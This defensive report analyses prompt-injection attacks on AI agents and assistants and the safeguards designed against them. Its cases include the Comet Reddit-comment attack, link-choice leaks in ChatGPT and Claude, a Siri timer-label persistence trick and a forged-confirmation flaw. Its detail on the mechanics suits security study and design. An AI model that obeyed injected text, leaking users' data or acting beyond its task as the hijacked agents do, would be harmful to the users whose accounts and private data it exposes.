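A six-digit security code contains about 20 bits. With 36 pages to choose from, each visit can reveal about 5.2 bits, so four visits are enough to leak the code. Because the pages could all be public, OpenAI's index makes this kind of leak harder but doesn't rule it out. Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT reuse a stored copy of a page for a few minutes, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either measure would reduce the leak, but small amounts of data could still get out.

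In *The Memory Heist* (July 2026), Ayush Paul exploited the same weakness in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Claude can remember facts from a user's past conversations and fetch web pages with a tool. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic had limited that tool to exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, so an attacker could not simply ask Claude to add a secret to an address and open it.

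Paul found that the tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched. An attacker's page could therefore offer Claude a set of links, and the ones Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person inspecting the page would have found nothing wrong.

In the Memory Heist, as in ShadowLeak, neither the private facts nor the requests had to pass through the user's device. Anthropic runs web fetching on its own servers, where the model already had the user's memories. Even if the requests had passed through the device, a check that inspected one address at a time would have found no private text in any of them. To catch the theft, it would have had to detect that a series of visits to one site depended on what Claude knew about the user.

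Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it fetches. That closes the gap, but Claude also can't follow a link from a report's contents page to a chapter unless the user supplies the chapter's address or a search returns it.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers Lockdown Mode, which avoids the need to judge individual links. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This prevents a leak that the link check allows, in which the assistant reveals data through its choice of link, because the attacker never learns which page the assistant read.

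Lockdown Mode removes or limits many of ChatGPT's features. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be old or missing, and ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers. It cannot download files for analysis, although users can still upload their own. Deep Research is disabled entirely, which would have prevented ShadowLeak, and so is agent mode, which carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI recommends the setting for people who handle sensitive data and considers it unnecessary for most users. On an eligible personal account, someone who needs a missing feature can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, but that chat then loses its protection.

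Connected apps are the main remaining way for data to get out. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, the administrator decides which apps stay available. OpenAI advises against allowing an app to write anything an attacker might be able to see. For example, a comment on a document shared outside the company could carry data out as effectively as a web address. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data out, but it gives the assistant access to more private data that could leak.

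Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. It also cannot prevent an instruction hidden in an uploaded file from making an answer wrong.

Users can turn the setting on from their own device, but the browsing it restricts happens on OpenAI's servers, so those servers presumably enforce it. An attacker who controlled the servers could therefore ignore the setting, and the device couldn't tell directly.

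## Browser agents: Comet and Chrome

Once the user had asked a question, ShadowLeak ran entirely on OpenAI's servers. A browser agent, by contrast, is an assistant that opens pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, so its actions pass through the device, where software could check them first. It can also use every account the user is logged in to. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed how a stranger could exploit this access in Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity.

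### A Reddit comment that could take over an account

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a demonstration in which a user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. A comment on the post contained instructions hidden behind Reddit's spoiler tag. Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request, and the model followed the comment's instructions. Without further action from the user, the agent found the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code from Perplexity, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

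This attacker only had to write a comment on someone else's site. The resulting actions ran in the user's browser, and none of them resembled summarising a page. A check in the browser with a record of which button the user had clicked could have blocked the agent from opening the account page or Gmail, or posting a reply. A blocklist of suspicious websites would not have helped, because Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail are all legitimate, and the agent posted the stolen code on the same page that the user had asked about.

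Two days after Brave reported the flaw, Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix. Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw seemed fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, then discovered that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack and reported it again.

Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. In October the same researchers, Chaikin and Sahib, used this feature to get instructions into Comet through an image. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, they wrote the instructions in faint blue on a yellow background, where a person would hardly notice them. Comet extracted the text and gave it to the model along with the user's question. A filter that examines only a page's text would miss this. Another browser, Fellou, was somewhat resistant to hidden instructions but treated visible ones as trusted.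 The user only had to ask Fellou to go to the attacker's page, because it sent the page's content to its model on arrival.

Brave was developing its own browsing agent and found the first flaw while comparing competitors, so it had a commercial interest in the results. It also wrote that agentic browsing would remain "inherently dangerous" until the whole category, presumably including its own product, improved.

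### Why the barrier between websites did not help

Browsers have long kept websites apart through the same-origin policy, which prevents code on a page from one origin from reading a page from another unless the second site permits it. An origin is roughly one website, identified by the protocol, host name and port in its address. If the attacker had put a working script in the Reddit comment, that script could not have read the user's Gmail.

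The same-origin policy restricts scripts in web pages, but a user can still read a code in Gmail and type it into Reddit. Comet's agent acted as the user. When it opened Gmail, the browser sent the user's login cookies, as it would for any tab, and Gmail returned the inbox. When it posted the reply, Reddit received an ordinary comment from a logged-in user. The model passed the code from one site to the other without any page reading another. Chaikin and Sahib therefore call the policy "effectively useless" against this attack.

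Eriksen, a security researcher, told Fortune (2025) that users of AI browsers delegate their authority to a system designed without strong isolation or a clear permission model. Other researchers interviewed were unsure whether the benefits of such agents justified the access they need.

Brave suggested four remedies: separate the user's instructions from page content, check each proposed action against the user's request, require the user's involvement in sensitive actions, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Brave points out that the first remedy is limited, because once a backend model has received both the request and the page, the browser has to treat the model's output as potentially unsafe, however carefully the browser labelled the two inputs.

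### Google's site limits

That December, Google published a design for Chrome's agent, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). It extends the idea of separate origins to the agent itself. Each task has a read-only set of origins, where the agent may only read pages, and a read-writable set, where it may also click and type. Private data from the web can move only from origins in these two sets to origins in the read-writable set.

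The planner, a Gemini model that chooses the agent's next step, can propose a new origin but cannot add one. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so a malicious page cannot manipulate it. The same kind of check applies when a page would send the agent to another origin, which should catch redirects like those that defeated an early version of ChatGPT's link check. A fixed rule also limits addresses the model writes to known, public ones, much as OpenAI's link check does.

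Chrome can also apply the limit within a page. Many pages contain frames from other sites, such as adverts, and the agent does not see a frame whose origin is missing from its sets. This keeps out a malicious advert but not a malicious product review, which usually comes from the shop's own origin.

Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable set. Parker explains that Google needed to see how the limits affected ordinary tasks before tuning them, but does not say how far this version restricts reading. In *Future Mode Part 2*, a later Google post for businesses, Berschadski (2026) describes limiting the agent to sites relevant to the task but does not distinguish reading from writing.

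### The second model

Chrome's User Alignment Critic is another model built with Gemini. It reviews each action the planner proposes and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. The planner must then revise its plan, and after repeated vetoes it can hand the task back to the user. The design draws partly on CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind.

The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not raw page content, so an injected instruction can mislead the planner without reaching the critic. In the Comet attack, such a critic would have had to decide whether opening Gmail helps to summarise a Reddit post. That is an easy question, especially for a model that has not read the attacker's explanation of why it does.

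This arrangement has two weaknesses. The critic is itself a language model, so it offers no guarantee. Parker also claims only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly", and the critic reviews proposals from a planner that has read the page. If the metadata includes the text that the planner proposes to type into a form, some of the attacker's wording could reach the critic. Without that text, the critic cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a login code. Parker does not define the metadata precisely enough to show which case applies.

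Chrome also runs a classifier that checks every page the agent visits for injected instructions while the planner is deciding what to do. If it finds any, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Parker presents this as a useful extra layer that will miss some attacks.

### Confirmations

Chrome's agent asks the user before visiting a sensitive site, such as one for banking or medical records. Chrome recognises these sites from a list. The agent also asks before signing in with Google Password Manager, whose stored passwords the model cannot read directly. It should also stop before making a payment, sending a message or taking another consequential action, and either get permission or ask the user to finish the step.

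The promise is weaker for payments and messages, where Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause". The difference makes sense because a sign-in with a stored password has to go through the password manager, where ordinary code can stop it every time. To pause before a payment on an unfamiliar website, the system has to recognize which button sends money. Berschadski makes the stronger claim that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action.

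The sign-in question would not have stopped the theft of the login code from Gmail, because the user was already logged in. For accounts that people stay logged in to, protection has to come from the site limits, the critic or a question about the action itself.

OpenAI also relies on the model to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, following a written policy described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested the policy on office tasks with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, which test for careless behaviour more than for injection. The policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of cases for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). So written instructions can help a lot with a careless model. They offer less assurance against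 injection, because a model that an attacker has misled about the task may also be wrong about whether to ask. Code outside the model can ask regardless, though each additional question makes users more likely to approve without reading.

The user can follow the agent's steps in a work log, and can pause the agent or take over. Chrome's History also marks the pages that the agent opened in the background. These features help a user who is watching or who later wants to find out what happened, but the agent in the Comet demonstration would have finished before most users looked.

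### Which parts run in the browser

Google is clearer about what each part does than about where it runs.

| Part | What makes the decision | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Gemini, after reading page content that Chrome sends it | Presumably Google's servers |
| Choosing the permitted sites | A gating function, which for new sites is a variant of the critic | Google does not say |
| Keeping the agent to those sites | Fixed enforcement of the chosen sets | At least partly in the browser |
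| Reviewing each action | The critic, a separate model built with Gemini | Google does not say |
| Asking before a sensitive site | A list | Probably the browser |
| Asking before a saved password is used | A fixed rule | Probably the browser |
| Asking before payments and messages | A mixture of rules and models | Google does not say |
| Detecting injected text | A classifier | Google does not say |

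Parker mentions on-device AI, but only as part of Chrome's existing protection against ordinary scams. The critic and the gating function might well be cloud models, since both have to interpret a request written in plain English.

Where the critic runs matters little if the attacker has only planted instructions in a review, but a great deal if they control the backend and can forge the planner's proposals. If the critic ran on the same servers, the attacker could approve those proposals and add any site to the permitted sets, and Chrome would then enforce limits the attacker had chosen. Chrome should still ask the user before opening a bank's website or signing in with a password, provided it can do so without approval from the server. Webmail that is already open might not have this protection.

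Parker says people can audit the site limits "within the client", meaning the browser. That is an advantage over rules hidden in a data centre, and it would be a larger one if the browser also chose the sites. For a simple task, the browser might choose them based on the user's own words and open tabs, or it could show the user the proposed list once at the start.

### A shopping task with a planted review

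Suppose a user asks Chrome's agent to find a plain blue T-shirt for under $25 on an online marketplace and add it to the cart. The marketplace goes into the read-writable set. In a review of one of the shirts, an attacker asks the agent to open the user's mail and copy the latest message into a public question about the product.

The review is part of the marketplace's own page, so Chrome sends it to the planner with everything else. The classifier may catch it there. If it doesn't, and the planner follows the review's instructions, the planner will next propose opening the mail site. That origin is not in either set, so the gating function has to decide whether to allow it. The function receives the user's request for a T-shirt and the agent's proposal to read mail, but not the review. It should refuse, in which case Chrome never loads the inbox and the attacker has no mail to steal.

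In Chrome's simpler first version, the critic might have to do more of this checking. It would also have a second chance to block the attack if the mail site somehow passed the first check, because posting a product question is not part of putting a shirt in the cart.

Now suppose that the review doesn't mention mail but claims that the maker has recalled this shirt and that the replacement is another listing, priced at $24. That listing belongs to the attacker. The planner acts on this claim and puts the $24 shirt in the cart. The site limits have no effect because the agent has stayed on a permitted site. The critic receives a proposal to add a blue T-shirt to the cart, which is what the user requested. This is a changed argument, but the critic cannot check the story about the recall because it is not allowed to read the page, the same isolation that protected it in the first version.

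The last safeguard is the user. In Google's example of the design, an agent buying a T-shirt stops at the payment page and asks the user to complete the order. Someone who remembers the reviews might notice the unfamiliar seller, but most people would probably pay because the shirt is blue and within their budget.

The device can catch some changed arguments more easily than others. If the review persuaded the agent to enter a different delivery address, the browser could compare that address with the one the user has saved for autofill, but it has no similar record of which T-shirt the user wants.

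A small change in the user's request also weakens the site limits. If the user adds "use the discount code they emailed me", the agent needs to read mail, so the mail site belongs in the read-only set. The original review then becomes dangerous again, because data is allowed to flow from readable sites to writable ones and the marketplace is writable. Only the critic and the pause before posting a message can keep the inbox's contents off a public product page.

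### How often attacks on current models succeed

These checks matter most when an injection has already misled the planner, which now happens much less often than in 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI described prompt injection as an open challenge for the agent in its Atlas browser. Seven months later, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios on which Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic counts resistance to injection in browsers, coding and computer use among that model's largest safety gains over Claude Opus 4.8.

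The comparable attack success rate was already low in late 2025. OwnYourAI puts it at 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against adaptive attackers, who design their attempts around the defence. At the time, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques already known to work.

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If an attack has failed in all of n independent scenarios, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about

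3 / n

which for 129 scenarios is 2.3%. Even this assumes that the scenarios resemble the attacks people will really attempt. The Decoder reports the number of scenarios but not the number of attempts in each, and the number of attempts can change such a result completely.

VentureBeat gives an example from February 2026, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

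1 − (1 − p)^k

and with p at 17.8% an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 30. The measured rate was still well short of that after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Repeating an attack pays off where the model is weak and may achieve nothing elsewhere.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish results on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark measures the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

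| Model | Attack success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 8.5% |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's report and the GPT figures from OpenAI. They are better for comparing a model with its predecessor than for ranking the companies, which may have used different attacks and safeguards. OpenAI's test used a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in 2026. Nobody had adapted them to GPT-6 Astra, so a determined attacker might do better. The attacks cover coding, tool use and computer use, so the test is relevant to browser agents but doesn't measure them separately.

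OpenAI measured a lower rate in its internal test, where an automated attacker succeeded in 0.21% of queries to GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trains its models with this attacker, so part of the improvement may be specific to the attacker's style.

Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 5. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls that model the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark, which suggests a rate below 2.0%. The test includes the finished product's safety classifier, which can pass requests to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 users sometimes have only Opus 4.8's resistance to injection. The contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that Anthropic tested injection again for Fable 5.2 in November.

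Even a low success rate can produce many successful attacks when one text reaches many agents. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and a review on a popular product can also reach many agents. If 10,000 shopping agents read the review and 0.21% follow its instructions, the attacker succeeds 21 times on average. Google therefore gives priority in its own testing to social media posts and adverts, which can reach many people, and to attacks that cause lasting harm, such as payments and stolen passwords.

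Google tests the agent on malicious sites built for the purpose. Security researchers write the initial attacks, and language models generate many variations of them. Google measures the attack success rate after each engineering change, but neither Parker nor Berschadski publishes it. Google also offers up to $20,000 to anyone who demonstrates a breach of the agent's security boundaries. A published rate for the whole system would be more informative than another score for a model alone, because it would show what share of attacks succeed despite the site limits, the critic and the confirmations.

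## Siri AI's check before an app acts

Apple has explained more fully than Google how its assistant decides when to ask the user. Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of the voice assistant on its phones and computers, in June 2026 (Apple, 2026) and released it with iOS 27 in September. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes the launch demonstration, in which a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri looked up the match schedule online, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, drafted an invitation with a menu and prepared to send it to a group chat.

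That task has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Siri read private messages, some written by other people, and could send text out.

### From a request to an app's action

Apps offer their actions to Siri through a framework called App Intents. To make an action available to Siri's model, a developer matches it to a schema, Apple's standard description of one type of action, such as deleting photos or creating a timer. The model then picks an action and fills in its arguments, and injected text can influence either choice. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 session for developers, uses the term "action poisoning" when injected text changes the action and "data poisoning" when it changes an argument. Apple's example of data poisoning is a message that the user meant for their mother but that goes to the attacker.

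Before the app runs the action, the system calls a component named Risk Evaluation. It combines fixed information about the action's side effects with the current state of the system:

risk evaluation(side effects, system state) → run or ask

If the risk is high, the system asks the user for confirmation. If the user declines, the app never receives the call.

The schema includes labels for an action's side effects, so developers don't have to add them. Apple considers an action risky if it deletes something on the device, could send data out, or changes content that the user shares with others. Because Apple assigns these labels, a careless developer presumably cannot mark a destructive action as harmless.

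Apple does not list what the system state contains. It warns that an action that sends data out may cause damage in a "poisoned context", so the state probably includes whether Siri has recently read text from outsiders. If so, Siri might send a dictated message without asking, but ask before sending the same message if it had just read a stranger's email. This would resemble the rule that Rehberger proposed for Gemini, but Siri would ask less often because it also considers how much harm the action could do. One difficulty is that many useful tasks would put the system in the same state as reading a stranger's email. To write the party invitation, for example, Siri had to read other people's messages.

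The inputs Apple describes do not include the call's arguments, such as a message's recipient. Unless Risk Evaluation also checks the recipient, it cannot distinguish a message to the user's mother from one to an attacker, so it can only ask the user about both or about neither.

Apple's session gives no threshold for "high" risk and no attack success rate, so an outsider cannot tell how often Siri asks or how many attacks get past the check.

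### A timer that stores instructions

Apple uses a fictional app, Loose Leaf, to show developers how to judge an action. The app is a social network for tea drinkers, with an assistant that organises tea parties. The assistant reads the user's calendar and a feed of friends' posts. Apple treats both as untrusted because anyone can send a calendar invitation and a "friend" can post anything.

| Action | What an attacker could achieve |
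|---|---|
| Order tea | Spend the user's money |
| Post to the public feed and fetch new posts | Publish private data |
| Delete a photo | Destroy it, especially if there is no undo |
| Set a brewing timer | Store instructions for a later attack |

The posting action is hard to check because one call both publishes text and returns strangers' posts to the model. A rule that allowed reading and blocked sending could not classify it. If the developer split it into two actions, a check could let the assistant read the feed freely and require the user's approval only for posting.

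A timer can carry malicious instructions into a later conversation, because Apple's schema for timers includes an optional label that the model writes. Suppose Siri reads a malicious calendar entry while answering a question, and the entry gets the model to create a timer whose label contains further instructions. The timer itself causes brief annoyance at worst, and no data leaves the phone, so a check that looks only for theft or deletion would allow it. When the user later asks which timers are running, Siri reads the list, the label enters the new conversation, and the model may follow the instructions in it.

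By then the malicious calendar entry is no longer in the conversation. Siri has read only the user's question and the user's own timers, one of which has the attacker's text in its label. A check that treats emails and invitations as untrusted but Clock data as trusted would miss that text. Gemini's long-term memory gave Rehberger the same opportunity, but few people would think to protect the Clock app.

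Apple concludes that the system can't always skip confirmation for timers. Asking about every timer would be tiresome, so whether the system asks depends on the system state. The wording of the question also matters, because almost anyone making tea would say yes to "Start a four-minute timer?", and the timer's label would be added without the user having read it.

Instead of asking the user to confirm the timer, the phone could record when the model wrote a label after reading untrusted text, and store that record with the timer. It would then treat reading the label later like reading a stranger's email, and require confirmation for any risky action that followed. Apple does not describe such a record. It would have to cover every app that stores text from Siri, including notes, reminders and calendar events, and stay with the text when it is copied from one app to another.

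### What a locked phone refuses

People can talk to Siri without unlocking their phone, and so can a thief. Apple therefore lets an action require that the device be unlocked. Each schema has a default rule based on how sensitive its data is. Developers may make the rule stricter, but if they try to weaken it, the app will not build and an error message gives the minimum allowed. For an action that uses no schema, developers set the rule themselves.

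This arrangement avoids the weakness in Amp, the coding assistant that edited its own allowlist because of injected text. Apple sets the lower limit before anyone installs the app, without involving Siri's model.

An unlocked phone is weak evidence of what its owner wants. It shows that someone entered a passcode or passed a face scan, perhaps several minutes ago, but not that they want to delete a photo. Prompt injection will usually take effect while the owner is using the phone, so requiring the phone to be unlocked won't block it then.

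### A hook for every tool call

Developers can also build their own assistant into an app with Apple's Foundation Models framework. The framework provides a hook called onToolCall, where developers can write their own action check. The hook runs each time the model produces a tool call, before the tool runs. If the developer's code raises an error in the hook, the tool does not run.

In Apple's example, the hook checks whether the requested tool's name matches that of the tea-ordering tool. If it does, the app asks the user to confirm. Every other tool runs immediately. Apple points out that this one piece of code covers all tool calls, which meets the first condition for a reference monitor, at least for the tools in that app.

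The hook covers every call, but the example checks only the tools it names. It lets the assistant post to the public feed without asking the user, although Apple identifies that tool as a way to leak data. Any tool the developer adds later would also run unchecked until someone named it in the hook. A safer version would list the harmless tools and ask the user about every other call. The developer could presumably also use the hook to inspect a call's arguments, for example to refuse an order for 500 boxes of tea or a delivery to an address the user has never saved.

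The hook could be especially useful when the model runs on a remote server. WWDC Index's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a machine transcript of a question session with Apple engineers, mentions apps that send requests to Apple's servers or to models from Anthropic and Google. The tools are still part of the app, so the hook should also intercept a call forged by a hijacked server. This is an inference from Apple's description of the hook, as the session does not discuss hijacked servers. The hook would miss any search or page visit that the model's provider ran on its own machines.

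### Fixed rules and marked text

Apple divides defences into deterministic ones, which behave the same way every time, and probabilistic ones, which work some of the time. Spotlighting is probabilistic. The developer puts tags around untrusted text to tell the model to treat it as information and not obey it. Apple recommends spotlighting but warns that an attacker can write text that cancels its effect. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models responded more to the style of a passage than to its label, which may explain why.

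Apple wants developers to start with deterministic rules because their guarantees are easier to audit and reason about. A reviewer can read about ten lines of the tea app's code and see that it never orders tea unless the confirmation function returns a yes, but can't tell from the code how often a model will respect a tag.

A second hook, historyTransform, runs before each time the model reads the conversation. Developers can use it to add spotlighting tags or replace personal data with a placeholder. The change lasts for only one reading, so the code must repeat it each time or store the altered version.

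Tagging private text and redacting it need almost identical code but give very different protection. The model still receives tagged text, so the protection depends on the model working as intended. Redaction removes the text before the model receives it, so an injection cannot extract it and an attacker on the server never gets it. Redaction is one of the few measures in Apple's session that would still help after someone had taken over the backend. It requires code that reliably recognises personal data, and it suits only tasks the model can do without that data, although an app could let the model choose "deliver to home" and then fill in the address itself.

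WWDC Index says that Siri AI combines confirmations with spotlighting. It classes confirmations as deterministic, but only the request for confirmation is, since the answer depends on a person who may be in a hurry.

### Which parts run on the phone

Siri's model may run in a data centre when it chooses an action. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* assigns "the most demanding tasks, including agentic tool-use" to servers with Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. These servers are part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running models without giving anyone, including Apple, access to the user's data. A phone requires attestation from such a server before sending it anything.

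The engineers in WWDC Index describe a single request as an exchange in several rounds. Siri does as much as it can on the device and calls a larger model when it has to. That model may reply that it needs more context, which the device then collects. If Siri needs a kind of data the user hasn't yet allowed it to use, the device may ask for permission.

Apple calls the layer that coordinates all this the "system orchestrator", according to Scientific American. It connects the phone's search index, the contents of the screen and the tools inside apps. Apple is less specific about where the orchestrator and the risk evaluation run.

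| Part | What Apple has published | Probable location |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chooses the action | Smaller tasks run on the device, demanding tool use on Private Cloud Compute | Both |
| System orchestrator | What it connects, and that device and server exchange several messages | Mostly the device |
| Risk Evaluation | Its two inputs, and that it runs before the action | The device |
| The action itself | It is part of an app | The device |

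The last column is inference. Risk Evaluation uses the state of the system and has to keep code in an installed app from running, and both are easiest to do on the phone. A server could also make the decision and tell the phone to ask the user, and nothing in the session rules that out.

If the check runs on the phone, an attacker who controls the server could send a forged tool call but could not skip the check. A forged request to delete photos should still trigger a confirmation prompt, because deletion is labeled high-risk wherever the request came from.

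A forged message might have a better chance of getting through. The system state may mainly record whether Siri has read suspicious text, which this attacker does not need. For example, if the user asked about the weather, the server could return a call to send a message, and the conversation on the phone would contain no outsider's text. To detect the attack, the phone would have to compare the call with the user's request, and Apple does not mention such a comparison. The server could also request more context from the phone first, as it does in normal use, and so collect private data to send in the message.

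Apple uses attestation, which is meant to keep the phone from connecting to a compromised server. Doing all the work on the phone would remove the server but not the risk of prompt injection, since researchers have attacked Apple's on-device model too.

### An app that said yes for the user

A flaw in the test version of macOS 27 let an app already running on the user's Mac get around Siri's confirmations without a prompt injection or a hijacked server.

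Apps on Apple's systems need the user's permission to read photos, contacts or location. An older rule, described in Apple's *SiriKit security for iOS, iPadOS, and watchOS*, applies the same permissions to anything Siri passes to an app. For example, if a payment app doesn't have permission to read the user's contacts and the user says "Pay my mother 10 dollars", the app receives the words "my mother" but not her name.

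Siri AI can, for example, send a photo through a messaging app that has no access to the photo library, as Ben (2026) explains in *Hey Siri, wer hat Ja gesagt?* on the German news site ifun.de. Siri asks the user before it hands over personal information. The user's approval replaces the permission the app would otherwise need, so a false approval is very useful to an attacker.

Guilherme Rambo, a developer and security researcher, found that a faulty permission check let an app send Siri a request that appeared to come from the user and then fake the user's confirmation. Siri treated both as real input. In Rambo's demonstrations, a specially prepared app obtained private photos and the user's location. It could also unlock a door with a lock connected to Apple Home.

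Rambo reported the flaw to Apple on 31 July. Apple fixed the permission check while macOS 27 was still in testing, and lists the flaw as CVE-2026-43736 in its security notes. Ben points out that Rambo's account does not show that the attack also worked on an iPhone.

Apple's risk evaluation may have worked as intended throughout. Even if it had given the door lock the highest risk rating and the user had been shown a clear question, the app would still have answered it. More frequent questions would only have produced more forged answers. Requiring the device to be unlocked would not have helped much either, since computers are normally unlocked while running apps.

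When Yair attacked Gemini, a real person said yes to a question they had not understood, but in Rambo's attack no person had to read the question, however clear it was. The device should therefore write the question itself and accept only an answer that it can trace to the person using it. For an action as serious as unlocking a house, the system could ask for a fingerprint, which would be much harder for another program to supply than a tap or a word.

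The same test applies to the original request. Siri attributed the request for the photos to the user, so a check that compared the action with that request would have found a match.

The flaw is also relevant to Apple's dispute with the European Union. Scientific American reports that Apple planned to withhold Siri AI from iPhones and iPads there at launch because it expected EU competition law to force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to user data. Apple argued that giving rivals this access would be dangerous. Ben thinks Rambo's discovery shows how important it is to keep an app's permissions separate from the assistant's, even when the assistant is Apple's own.

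### Green's objection

Apple's privacy promises for Siri AI focus on the server, which erases the user's data after answering. In June, the cryptographer Matthew Green accepted that this probably protects the data from the company that runs the model, as it was designed to. But he objected that an agent has to communicate with the outside world to be useful, and private inference does not limit what the agent sends there.

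Green's example is a business dinner for six people. The assistant reads the user's messages to find out when everyone is free and learns that one guest has an allergy. It may also learn that the guest is having an affair. The most efficient way to find a restaurant might be to give a search engine or an outside model a long list of facts about the guests. The assistant would then have shared more than the task required, even though the private server worked as promised and no attacker was involved.

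Green adds that strangers can influence the assistant through the lethal trifecta. The company that designs the assistant could also program it to collect information for advertising, or a government could require it to report suspected crimes. The encryption could work as intended without preventing either.

Some of Apple's limits do bear on these problems. For example, Siri AI cannot read a web page from a link that the user pastes. KNTS reports in *Apple is making Siri AI say no more clearly* that the second test version of iOS 27 added an instruction to refuse such requests. The instruction alone would be weak protection, but Siri could not read such links even before Apple added it. This limit keeps one source of hostile text away from the model. It also prevents a pasted link from making Siri request an address chosen by an attacker, which is how data was stolen in the ShadowLeak attack.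 Apple has not explained the limit, so security may not have been the motive.

Apple's engineers also say that Siri gives other companies' apps only the data that the user's request calls for, according to WWDC Index. This limit directly addresses Green's worry about oversharing. It works less well after an injection, because the attacker may have changed what the request appears to call for. The engineers acknowledge that Apple's guarantees no longer apply if an app's developer sends the data on to an outside model.

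Confirmations reduce part of the remaining risk. A user who sees the text of an invitation before Siri sends it can remove the remark about the affair. Searches are harder to control this way because people will not approve the wording of every query. Apple does not explain in its developer session how Siri decides which private facts a query may contain. A rule on the phone could help, for instance by blocking names and phone numbers in searches unless the user had spoken them, but it would miss a guest's medical condition described in ordinary words.

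An action check offers almost no protection against Apple, the system's designer. Apple writes the model's instructions, the labels for side effects and the code that evaluates them, so it could change all three together. Apple publishes its server software for inspection, so outside researchers might notice such a change, but they could not prevent it. Green concludes that protection against the designer has to come from law, politics and companies' incentives.

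### What users can switch off

Users can reduce the danger by limiting what Siri can access and use. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says they can take some control over this and explains why they might want to. iOS 27 combines Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search, so a person who pulls down on the screen to look for an app or a contact now also invokes Siri. Klosowski considers the new version far more powerful and arguably more useful, but notes that it has deeper access to the phone.

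Blocking Siri's access to data is less precise than Risk Evaluation but in one respect stronger. If Siri cannot read a user's messages, it cannot leak them, even if an email has misled the model or an attacker has taken over the server, and the phone does not have to judge individual requests. But each restriction also makes Siri less useful. Without access to messages, for example, it would not have found the coconut cookies.

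In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple product manager said that organisations cannot restrict Apple's AI features to on-device processing, though administrators can manage or turn off individual features. Anyone who wants to keep data away from the cloud therefore has to give up whole features, including the parts that would have run locally.

Siri also keeps its conversation history and syncs it across the user's devices. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* explains how to have old chats deleted automatically. Deleting them reduces the amount of private text stored, and may also remove injected instructions that could take effect again if the user reopened an old conversation. It would presumably not remove a malicious timer label, which is stored with the timer.

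### Jobs without a fresh command

Apple has held back some of the features that would test its check hardest. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported on 3 November that John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once Apple can be sure users understand the risks. Five days later, AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported that Siri could already handle some tasks in a test version of iOS 27.3.

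Chawake (2026) reports in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* that Ternus is pressing engineers to speed up and that an agentic Siri could arrive as early as next year. Apple could still wait until "users understand the risks", but a company under competitive pressure could easily decide that this condition has been met. Understanding is also a weak safeguard on its own, because even someone who knows exactly what prompt injection is can't see instructions hidden in an email.

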